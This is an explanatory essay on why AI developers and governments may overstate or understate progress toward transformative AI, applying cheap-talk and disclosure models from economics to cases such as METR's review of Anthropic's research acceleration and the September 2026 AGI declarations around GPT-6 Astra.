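# Why AI Developers and Governments Overstate or Understate How Close Transformative AI Is

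## What developers and governments know, and who is listening

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often tell the public how far AI has advanced and how soon it will change the economy, and so do the governments that regulate, fund and buy from them. Both know more than their listeners about the pace of progress, and both gain or lose depending on what listeners believe. A company raising money benefits if investors think a breakthrough is near. The same company may also face a law that imposes new duties once a model reaches some level of ability, called a capability threshold, and it then benefits if the regulator thinks that level is still some way off. A government may want voters to believe their country leads in AI but not to worry about their jobs.

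This means listeners have to work out what a statement commits the speaker to and what the speaker could have known, but it doesn't make any particular statement false.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as future AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Because the definition is based on effects, a highly capable model that hardly anyone used would not meet it. Karnofsky wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, a colleague there, later conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Forecasters usually turn it into something they can measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,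 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, mentions measures such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes it as the rallying term of a small group of researchers who kept hoping for thinking machines through the slump of the 1990s, long before business leaders adopted it. AGI still has no generally accepted test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

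AGI has many competing definitions. OpenAI's founding charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion, according to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* instead compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57 percent. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because that year's language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

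Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used rival definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a ladder of capability levels, on psychometric profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, there was too little evidence to decide. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdicts on particular systems are therefore dated, but whether a system counts as AGI still depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can say "we have arrived", and that this moment moves share valuations and can trigger or postpone regulation.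 Siegler (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the term contractual force. When OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a threshold.

Agreeing on a test would reduce the room for choice, but a company could still choose which accurate score to quote. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the testers' standard set-up. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society gives both figures, along with the testers' caution that a top score on the benchmark would not prove AGI.

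Differences in timing leave further room for overstatement and understatement. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: a capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it; companies put it into widely used products or workflows; and it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption, although software can spread much faster. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A speaker can exploit these gaps by describing a new capability in terms that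 suggest economic upheaval, or by citing stable employment figures as evidence that the capability does not exist.

### What insiders can see

Developers often have better models than the ones they sell. AGI Society notes that within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and disclosed that a more capable internal model had generated the proof, which Astra then helped to formalise and check. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress by Astra alone would have underestimated it. Companies also use such models for their own research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sets out what outsiders would need to know about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and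 governance.

Developers also learn from their own training runs how much ability they get for a given amount of computing power and data. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this relation a "production function", a term from economics. Anyone with a good estimate of it could judge how much further progress money could buy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the models did on internal evaluations, and that policymakers sometimes have to decide without such evidence.

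The most valuable private information probably concerns research acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI does part of the research. Sarma and colleagues consider this the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. The companies hold the data that would measure it best (productivity metrics, logs of code changes and analyses of the research pipeline). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has seen some of this material at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, lists non-public evidence that includes internal suites of AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of model use within the company.

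METR later got much wider access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

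Developers seem to know less about each other than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information privately, so company researchers study each other's papers and risk reports, as any outsider can. Staff who change employers presumably take some knowledge with them.

Governments have a different mix of information from developers. Their intelligence services watch foreign programmes, and they may classify the research they fund, but they depend heavily on developers for information about the models themselves. An official who misjudges domestic progress may just be repeating what a company said, in which case any distortion began with the company.

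People with privileged access are also far from knowing how close transformative AI is. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty.

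Outsiders can sometimes infer private beliefs from conduct. Levin and Maas suggest watching for unusual moves, such as a laboratory suddenly seeking vastly more money or a government putting opaque funding into private partnerships, and asking what the actor knows. When they tried this in 2020, no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have afforded to provide it. Presumably, no laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was close enough to reach with an all-out effort. Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it is still imperfect evidence because investors can get carried away and governments can spend heavily on mistakes.

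### Who is listening

The table shows whether each audience gives a speaker reason to claim more progress or an earlier arrival ("up"), or less progress or a later arrival ("down").

| Audience | Pull on a developer | Pull on a government |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Up: a near breakthrough justifies a high valuation | Up: optimism draws capital to domestic industry |
| Customers | Up on usefulness, down on risk | Up, if it wants businesses to adopt AI |
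| Recruits | Up: researchers want to be where the breakthrough happens | Up, if public bodies compete for the same people |
| Rival companies | Up to look ahead; silence to protect methods | Weak |
| Regulators | Down near a capability threshold; up when asking for rules or support | Up for an agency seeking powers; down for a ministry opposed to new rules |
| Voters | Up on benefits, down on danger and job losses | Up on national success, down on danger and job losses |
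| Foreign governments | Up when seeking deals abroad; silence on methods they could copy | Up to deter rivals or rally allies; down or silence to hide a lead or avoid a race |

These incentives are inferred from what each audience can give or take away, and a speaker may resist them. They also conflict, because a public statement reaches every audience. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts bring in funding, attract talent and signal that regulation is urgent. A developer may welcome the funding and recruits but not the regulation.

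A government's foreign audience can matter more than its other audiences. Levin and Maas argue that a state that believes a huge, well-funded project could reach AGI within a few years will assume its rival could do the same, and may start early for fear of coming second. A president who announces that AGI is close therefore risks starting a race, while a defence ministry that speaks for the same government has a strong incentive to describe the rival as already close when it wants a larger budget.

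### Telling a motive from a distortion

Overstatement means claiming more progress, or an earlier arrival of transformative AI, than the speaker's own evidence supports, and understatement means claiming less progress or a later arrival. People call overstatement hype when its purpose is promotion. Withholding means saying nothing, or removing evidence, without making a false claim. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment were withholding, whether or not the reason given was good, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made them.

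Sincere errors, in which the speaker reads the evidence honestly but gets it wrong, are common in this field. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with the AI tools of the day but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A company that had surveyed those programmers and published their answers would have announced, in good faith, a speed-up that did not exist. Governments make such mistakes at greater expense. From 1983 to 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI, having misjudged how near the technology was.

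An incentive gives speakers a motive to distort their claims, but it doesn't show that they did. Showing distortion requires comparing a claim with the private evidence the speaker had at the time or with what later happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar approach, which it calls "trust but verify." It recognizes that developers have distinctive expertise about their technology, but says outsiders still need to be able to check their claims.

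Comparing public claims with private evidence is the stronger test, because to overstate or understate is to depart from the evidence one has. That evidence rarely becomes public, but enough did in one case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered an "experimental" version, tuned for conversational style, on a public leaderboard, and that version differed substantially from the model it released. Meta knew which model it had submitted, so an honest misreading of the evidence is unlikely to explain any impression that the released model had earned the ranking. Outside evaluators can make the comparison more systematically, as METR did when it read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

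Later events are easier to observe but harder to interpret. A failed forecast may have been reasonable when the speaker made it, and an exaggerated one may come true by luck. A long run of errors that favor the speaker's interests is stronger evidence that the speaker shaded the truth, but even that has an innocent explanation. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so a company can fill up with sincere optimists. Forecasts also affect the outcomes they predict by attracting money and talent.

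Neither internal documents nor later events can contradict a claim that gives no threshold and no date. Cotra complains that most of what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove, and the same is true of much of what they say about AGI.

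## How a known bias changes what a statement can tell the listener

A claim that nobody can check may still be informative if the listener knows the direction and rough size of the speaker's bias. Economists have studied this with small mathematical models since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of them into two families. In models of cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

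The examples below put progress towards transformative AI on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (it has arrived). A developer knows its own position, but listeners know only that every position is equally likely, so their best guess before the developer speaks is 0.5. The solution to each model is an equilibrium, a pattern of speaking and interpreting in which neither side would gain by changing only its own part.

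### When talk is cheap

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a biased speaker can convey when lying carries no direct penalty. Suppose the developer wants listeners to place it 0.05 higher than it really is. If its true position is 0.60, it wants them to believe 0.65 but not 0.90, perhaps because it would lose credibility later. Listeners want to believe the true value. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between what listeners believe and what that side wants them to believe.

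Listeners cannot rely on an exact number from the developer. If they took its announcements at face value, the developer at 0.60 would announce 0.65. Listeners know about the bias, so they would subtract 0.05, but the developer would foresee this and announce 0.70. Whatever discount listeners apply, the developer gains by overstating by 0.05 more than that.

Broad ranges work better. The developer says only which range it is in, and listeners assume the midpoint. This is stable only if a developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges is indifferent between the two messages; otherwise, developers just to one side of it would switch. The developer on the boundary wants listeners to believe a value 0.05 above it, so the two midpoints must lie equally far on either side of that value, which requires the upper range to be longer than the lower one. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani,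 Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here.

With three ranges, the lengths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so 3x + 0.6 = 1 and x is about 0.13. The cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four ranges, 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so there can be at most three messages.

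| True position | Possible wording | What listeners conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "It is early days" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "We are making steady progress" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "We are close" | 0.73 |

The highest claim is the vaguest. "We are close" covers more than half the scale, so a listener cannot tell a developer that is halfway there from one that is nearly finished. The admission of little progress is four times as precise. The wording is only a convention. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, from a Stanford course, that "tea" and "coffee" would work as well if listeners knew what they stood for. Vague claims about AGI may therefore be all that a speaker with a stake in the matter can credibly make, although people also speak vaguely for worse reasons.

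Listeners still learn a good deal, as their typical error (the root mean square) falls from 0.29 to 0.13. The developer doesn't fool them on average, because listeners' conclusions, weighted by how often they hear each message, still average 0.5. The bias makes communication less precise, which hurts both sides, and it doesn't improve the developer's reputation.

The larger the bias, the fewer distinct messages the developer can use. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate a maximum of seven at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At 0.25, the upper of two ranges would have to be longer than the lower by 1, the length of the whole scale, so at that bias or above the developer can convey nothing. A speaker who wants listeners to believe the highest possible figure, whatever the truth, can't convey anything either. Smith proves this by noting that if two messages led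 to different beliefs, every such speaker would send the one that led to the higher belief, and listeners would stop learning from it. A company that only wanted the highest share price would be in this position.

These results assume that listeners can adjust their response by degrees. But many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to invest or pass a law, and in those a biased speaker can change the outcome. Suppose an investor would fund any developer above 0.5. With a bias of 0.05, every developer above 0.45 wants the money and asks for it. The investor can tell only that a developer who asks is somewhere between 0.45 and 1. The average in that range is 0.725, so the investor rationally agrees. Developers between 0.45 and 0.5 then get money that a fully informed investor would have refused. A request can still persuade the investor at much larger biases, up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.3,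 every developer above 0.2 asks for funding, their average is 0.6, and the investor still agrees.

The pattern reverses for a speaker that wants to look less advanced, as a developer near a legal threshold might when speaking to a regulator. Dean (2017) derives this case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University. With a downward bias of 0.05, the cuts move to about 0.53 and 0.87. The modest claim is now the vague one, covering everything from no progress to a little past halfway, while an admission of being far along places the developer between 0.87 and 1. "It is early days" therefore means "below 0.53" from a speaker known to lean downwards, compared with "below 0.13" from one known to lean upwards.

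The three-message pattern is not the only equilibrium. If listeners ignore everything the developer says, it has no reason to choose its words carefully, so they are right to ignore it. Economists call this babbling. There is also a two-message equilibrium, with its cut at 0.40. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a reason to expect the three-message equilibrium, which is the most informative. Suppose a developer has made no progress and would like listeners to believe 0.05. Listeners put it at 0.5 under babbling and at 0.2 with two messages, and in both cases it would rather they knew the truth. With three messages they put it at 0.07, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is. Sobel describes two small changes to the model that each rule out any equilibrium in which a developer with no progress would prefer listeners to know the truth. One adds a slight penalty for lying, and the other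 adds a few speakers who always tell the truth and a few listeners who always believe what they hear.

Real speakers may be more candid than that. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as the theory predicts, but often conveyed more than its most informative equilibrium allows. In their own tests, AI models played the speaker. At a bias of 0.12, the models' messages carried about 82 percent of the available information, compared with the 18 percent the theory predicts. The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. A company with a great deal of money at stake is probably more strategic than a student in a laboratory, so the prediction may fit it better. Still, the evidence suggests treating three messages as a guide to how much a strategic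 speaker would reveal, since some speakers may reveal more.

### When the speaker can prove its claim

A developer can sometimes back its words with evidence, for example by letting an outside evaluator test a model. Suppose developers' positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer wants to look as advanced as possible and can either show its exact position or say nothing. If listeners first assume that silent developers are average, at 0.5, every developer above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Those still silent then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too. The average keeps halving until only a developer with nothing to show has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. The argument goes back to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

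If developers want to look less advanced, the same reasoning implies that the least advanced would disclose first, and listeners would end up reading silence as a sign of great progress. Sobel shows that unravelling works for an upward-leaning speaker that can prove its position is *at least* some level, and that the ability to prove it is *at most* some level creates no new equilibria. A downward-leaning speaker, however, needs to prove "at most", which is harder. A developer can easily prove a minimum level by having a model solve a hard problem in front of witnesses, but it can hardly prove a maximum, because listeners cannot rule out a better model inside the company, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The pressure to disclose is therefore probably stronger on developers that want to impress than on those that want to seem harmless.

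Even developers that want to impress often keep quiet, partly because disclosure has a cost. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which the speaker bears a fixed cost for disclosing, such as the price of an audit or the help that the evidence gives rivals. Suppose this cost is 0.2, in the same units as progress, and developers disclose only when their progress is above a cutoff T. A developer exactly at T gets T − 0.2 if it discloses. If it stays silent, listeners assign it the average of everyone below T, which is T/2. It is indifferent when T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4. Everyone below 0.4 stays silent, and listeners estimate their progress at 0.2. On this scale, the cutoff is always twice the cost, and nobody discloses if the cost is 0.5 or more.

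Disclosure raises listeners' beliefs about some developers and lowers them about others, leaving the average unchanged. Smith notes that speakers therefore gain nothing on average to offset their losses from disclosing, and would do better to commit in advance to never disclosing. In the example, the 60 percent of developers above the cutoff each lose 0.2 by disclosing, which they accept to avoid being mistaken for the other 40 percent. The public may still prefer disclosure, since evidence that helps a rival can also help everyone else.

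Speakers may stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing, if listeners doubt that they have evidence. In a model by Dye (1985), which Smith also covers, some speakers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so speakers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that one developer in five has no evidence. Developers with evidence then disclose it only if it puts them above a cutoff of about 0.31. Of 100 developers, 20 are silent because they have no evidence, and their average is 0.50. About 25 more withhold evidence that puts them below the cutoff, and their average is about 0.15. The average of all the silent developers is (20 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.15) ÷ 45, or about 0.31, which is what a developer at the cutoff would get by disclosing. If half of developers had no evidence, the cutoff would rise to 0.41, but it can never reach the overall average of 0.5. A developer with disappointing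 results therefore benefits when outsiders are unsure whether it ran the test.

Smith suggests using the cost explanation when outsiders know that the evidence exists, and Dye's when they don't. By that rule, the cost explanation applies to Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment of research acceleration. METR had read the material, so it was clear that Anthropic had something to withhold. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help rivals, which is a cost of a sort.

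Both models assume that listeners draw the right conclusion from silence, but many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which speakers disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many listeners were not suspicious enough of what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback, and speakers, on average, predicted the listeners' reactions accurately. The public gets little such feedback about AI developers because it rarely finds out what a silent company knew.

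### When proof of progress triggers a cost

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosing evidence is the same whatever the evidence shows, an assumption that Smith says critics commonly object to. For an AI developer, the cost may well depend on what the evidence shows. Evidence of a modest advance does little except please investors, while evidence of a very large one may also bring new legal duties.

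The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Developers want to look as advanced as possible, and can either prove how advanced they are or stay silent. A developer at or below 0.8 can disclose its position without penalty. Above 0.8, disclosure triggers duties that lower the developer's payoff by 0.6, and a developer can avoid these duties by staying silent.

Suppose that everyone below some cutoff T is silent, and so is everyone above 0.8. Listeners assign the silent their average position:

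- The lower group has size T and average T/2, so it contributes T²/2.
- The upper group has size 0.2 and average 0.9, so it contributes 0.18.
- The average of all the silent is (T²/2 + 0.18) ÷ (T + 0.2).

A developer exactly at T gets T if it discloses and this average if it stays silent, and it must be indifferent between the two. Setting them equal gives T² + 0.4T − 0.36 = 0, so T is about 0.43.

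Nobody gains by deviating. A developer between 0.43 and 0.8 does better by disclosing than by accepting 0.43, while one below 0.43 is better off keeping quiet. Even a developer at 1 would get only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by disclosing, less than the 0.43 it gets for silence.

So the developers who stay silent are the least advanced and the most advanced. They make up about 63 percent of all developers, and nearly a third of them are above 0.8. A listener's best guess for a silent developer is 0.43, but that describes neither group well, because the lower group averages 0.22 and the upper group 0.9. Wagenhofer (1990), which Smith summarises, found a similar pattern in a model where a firm worries that good news will provoke another party into harming it. In some equilibria of that model, the firm discloses only moderate values.

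Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example. If listeners read silence as no progress, a silent developer gets 0. A developer just above 0.8 gets a little over 0.2 by disclosing, after the cost, so it discloses like everyone else.

The outcome depends on how suspicious listeners are at first. Suppose they guess how advanced silent developers are, see who stays silent as a result, and revise the guess to that group's average. Guesses that start above about 0.26 move towards 0.43, and the most advanced developers stay hidden, while guesses that start below it move towards 0, and everyone discloses. Listeners who start by assuming that a silent developer is average, at 0.5, therefore end up in the equilibrium with hidden leaders. That seems the likelier outcome unless someone requires disclosure, because the listeners in the experiments by Jin and colleagues were trusting.

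### When investors and regulators hear the same statement

So far the speaker has had one audience, or several it can treat as one. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who cannot prove anything and faces two audiences with different effects on its interests. It shows that a public statement to both can be believable even when a private statement to either would not be.

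This example uses their set-up with invented numbers. Transformative AI is either near or far, and only the developer knows which. If investors believe it is near, the developer gains 3 if they are right, because it can use the money immediately, and 1 if they are wrong. If regulators believe it is near, they impose duties on the developer that reduce its payoff by 2, whether they are right or wrong.

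In private, whatever the truth, the developer would tell investors "near", because doing so gains it 3 or 1, and would tell regulators "far". Both audiences know this and ignore what they hear. In public, it must give both the same answer. If they believe that answer, the developer's payoffs are as follows.

| Truth | Developer says "near" | Developer says "far" |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
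| Far | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The developer does best by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own examples include a firm that wants a high bond rating but also wants its union to moderate wage demands, and a politician who addresses liberals and conservatives together.

Opposing incentives keep the developer honest in the example only because the cost of regulation lies between what the developer gains from investors by saying "near" when AI is far and what it gains by saying so when AI is near. If regulation cost 4, the developer would always say "far", and if it cost 0.5, it would always say "near". The public statement is therefore informative only because saying "near" gains the developer more from investors when AI really is near. It is unclear whether this holds for real AI companies, since a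 company far from its goal may need investors' money more than one that is close.

A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose that a developer gains 1 by telling a security agency the truth, whether transformative AI is near or far off, but loses 3 if investors learn that it is far off. In private, the developer would be honest with the agency. In public, it would say "near" regardless, and the agency would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to treaty negotiations, where public sessions might produce only posturing. They prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together, but the reverse doesn't hold. Confidential briefings can therefore be more or less honest than public statements, depending on whether the developer has a reason to mislead the people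 being briefed.

The developer may also prefer to make no public statement. Suppose investors respond to silence by acting as if AI is near, and regulators by acting as if it is far. Silence then gives the developer a payoff of 3 when AI is near and 1 when it is far, compared with 1 and 0 from an honest public answer. Farrell and Gibbons expect that a speaker in this position might refuse to speak in public while happily making meaningless statements in private. The benefits of a shared audience then depend on whether someone can make the developer answer.

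When progress can fall anywhere on a scale, rather than being one of two possibilities, even a public statement kept honest by a second audience is imprecise. Smith describes a model by Gigler (1994) in which a firm about to sell shares wants investors to think demand for its product is high and a competitor to think it is low. The firm can tell neither of them anything credible in private, but in public it can credibly name a range, though never an exact figure, as in Sobel and Crawford's model. A laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, supports the general idea, since adding a second audience clearly changed what speakers communicated to the first.

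### Where the models fit badly

All of the cheap-talk results depend on listeners knowing the size and direction of the speaker's bias. A developer that is raising money and lobbying against a new rule in the same month has reasons both to overstate and to understate, and outsiders can only guess which are stronger. A wrong guess can lead to a large error. A listener who hears "it is early days" from a speaker thought to be biased upwards will place the developer at 0.07. If the developer is in fact biased downwards, the correct reading is about 0.27, the midpoint of its lowest range.

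**Sincere disagreement.** The models assume that the speaker and listener start with the same beliefs, so any gap between them comes from the speaker's private evidence or interests. But AI researchers who look at the same data often disagree about timing, and a listener who discounts a sincere optimist's forecast is correcting for a bias the optimist doesn't have. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies speakers and listeners who start from different beliefs, where the speaker dislikes being seen to disagree. The speaker then discloses only part of its evidence, and what it discloses tends to confirm the starting view of whichever side is more confident. An adviser who tells a confident minister what the minister already thinks would fit this model, even with no financial interest in the answer.

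Farrell and Gibbons explicitly leave out reputation, which might lead a speaker to tell the truth against its short-term interest. This omission matters in practice because company managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that standard disclosure models cannot explain how often they do so. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. An AI developer has similar reasons for candour if it expects to face the same regulators for a decade, but fewer if it expects to reach transformative AI first and to need nobody's trust afterwards.

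**Speakers who don't know the truth.** In these models, a developer knows its position exactly, except in Dye's model, where some speakers have no evidence. Real developers have partial and sometimes misleading evidence, like the programmers in METR's trial who felt faster while working more slowly. Subtracting a known bias from the programmers' answers would not have recovered the truth, because they were not deliberately distorting them. Speakers also choose how much to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) extends Sobel and Crawford's model to a speaker who decides what to learn before talking, as a lobbyist does when studying a regulation. A developer that would have to report an alarming result could choose not to run the test and then say honestly that it had no evidence of a problem.

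## Why developers overstate progress

A frontier developer spends heavily on chips, training and testing long before a model earns anything. By the time the model has paying customers, the developer is usually spending even more on the next one. Investors cover the shortfall. Because the company has little or no profit, the price they pay for a stake depends mostly on what they think its future models will do.

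### What a claim of nearness is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much timing matters. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $1 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and want a return of 15 percent a year. If they think AGI is ten years away, the company is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.15^10 today, or about $247 billion. If they think it is five years away, the company is worth about $497 billion. To raise $25 billion, the founders would have to sell about 10 percent of the company in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Persuading investors that AGI will come five years sooner raises the company's value about as much as persuading them that it is twice as likely to come at all.

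In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) writes that forecasts of imminent AGI from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off."

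Customers are also drawn to developers that seem close to transformative AI. A business that builds its software around one company's models wants that company to still be among the leaders in a few years. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pitched GPT-6 Astra to businesses as the world's most intelligent model. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude in some areas.

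Recruits tend to follow people they respect. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that when he looked into AI in the early 2010s, many of his smartest college friends already worked in it, which he took as a strong signal. A developer that convinces a few admired researchers that transformative AI is close can expect others to follow.

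The effect on rivals is harder to predict, because a claim to be far ahead may scare off their backers, but rivals also learn from it what is possible. In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Altman whether a small team with $10 million could build a serious language model. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at this, but that people should try anyway. About a year and a half later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to OpenAI's best.

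### Optimists who join

People who work at an AI developer may believe its most optimistic claims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to work at the companies pursuing them.

If optimists are more likely to work at AI companies, forecasts there can be much earlier than the field's without any dishonesty. Suppose researchers' honest forecasts of when AGI will arrive follow a bell curve with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of ten years. If the tenth with the earliest forecasts take jobs at AI companies, forecasts inside those companies will average about 2027. A penalty for lying would not change these forecasts, because they are honest. Investors probably strengthen this selection by giving more money to the founders who sound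 most certain.

Brockman's history fits this account, because he took AGI seriously before he had any financial stake in it. He told Stratechery that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence had inspired him when he was learning to program. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, looked at the language systems of the day and decided they would never lead to AGI. He changed his mind after the advances in neural networks that began in 2012. While working at the payments company Stripe, he ran a weekly reading group on the long-term future of AI, and he left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

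A prior belief can still be distorted later, since founders and employees usually own shares and people find it easy to believe what benefits them financially. But because the belief came first, a listener can't treat the gap between industry and academic forecasts as a measure of dishonesty. The gap is real. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But selection could also favour people who understand the technology better, in which case the optimists' forecasts would deserve more weight.

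### The AGI declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was more cautious elsewhere in the briefing, saying that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He had hedged similarly before the launch, telling Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, and calling AGI a "blurry thing."

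OpenAI's official account listed benchmark scores in its launch posts, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) observes, and didn't use the term "AGI." Altman had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term."

OpenAI's suppliers were less restrained. On 5 September Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI." The next day Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that "AGI has arrived." He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next. The post had more than 10 million views by Monday morning. Huang had first posted a figure of 300,000 for the training run, then deleted it (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

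Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions," as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

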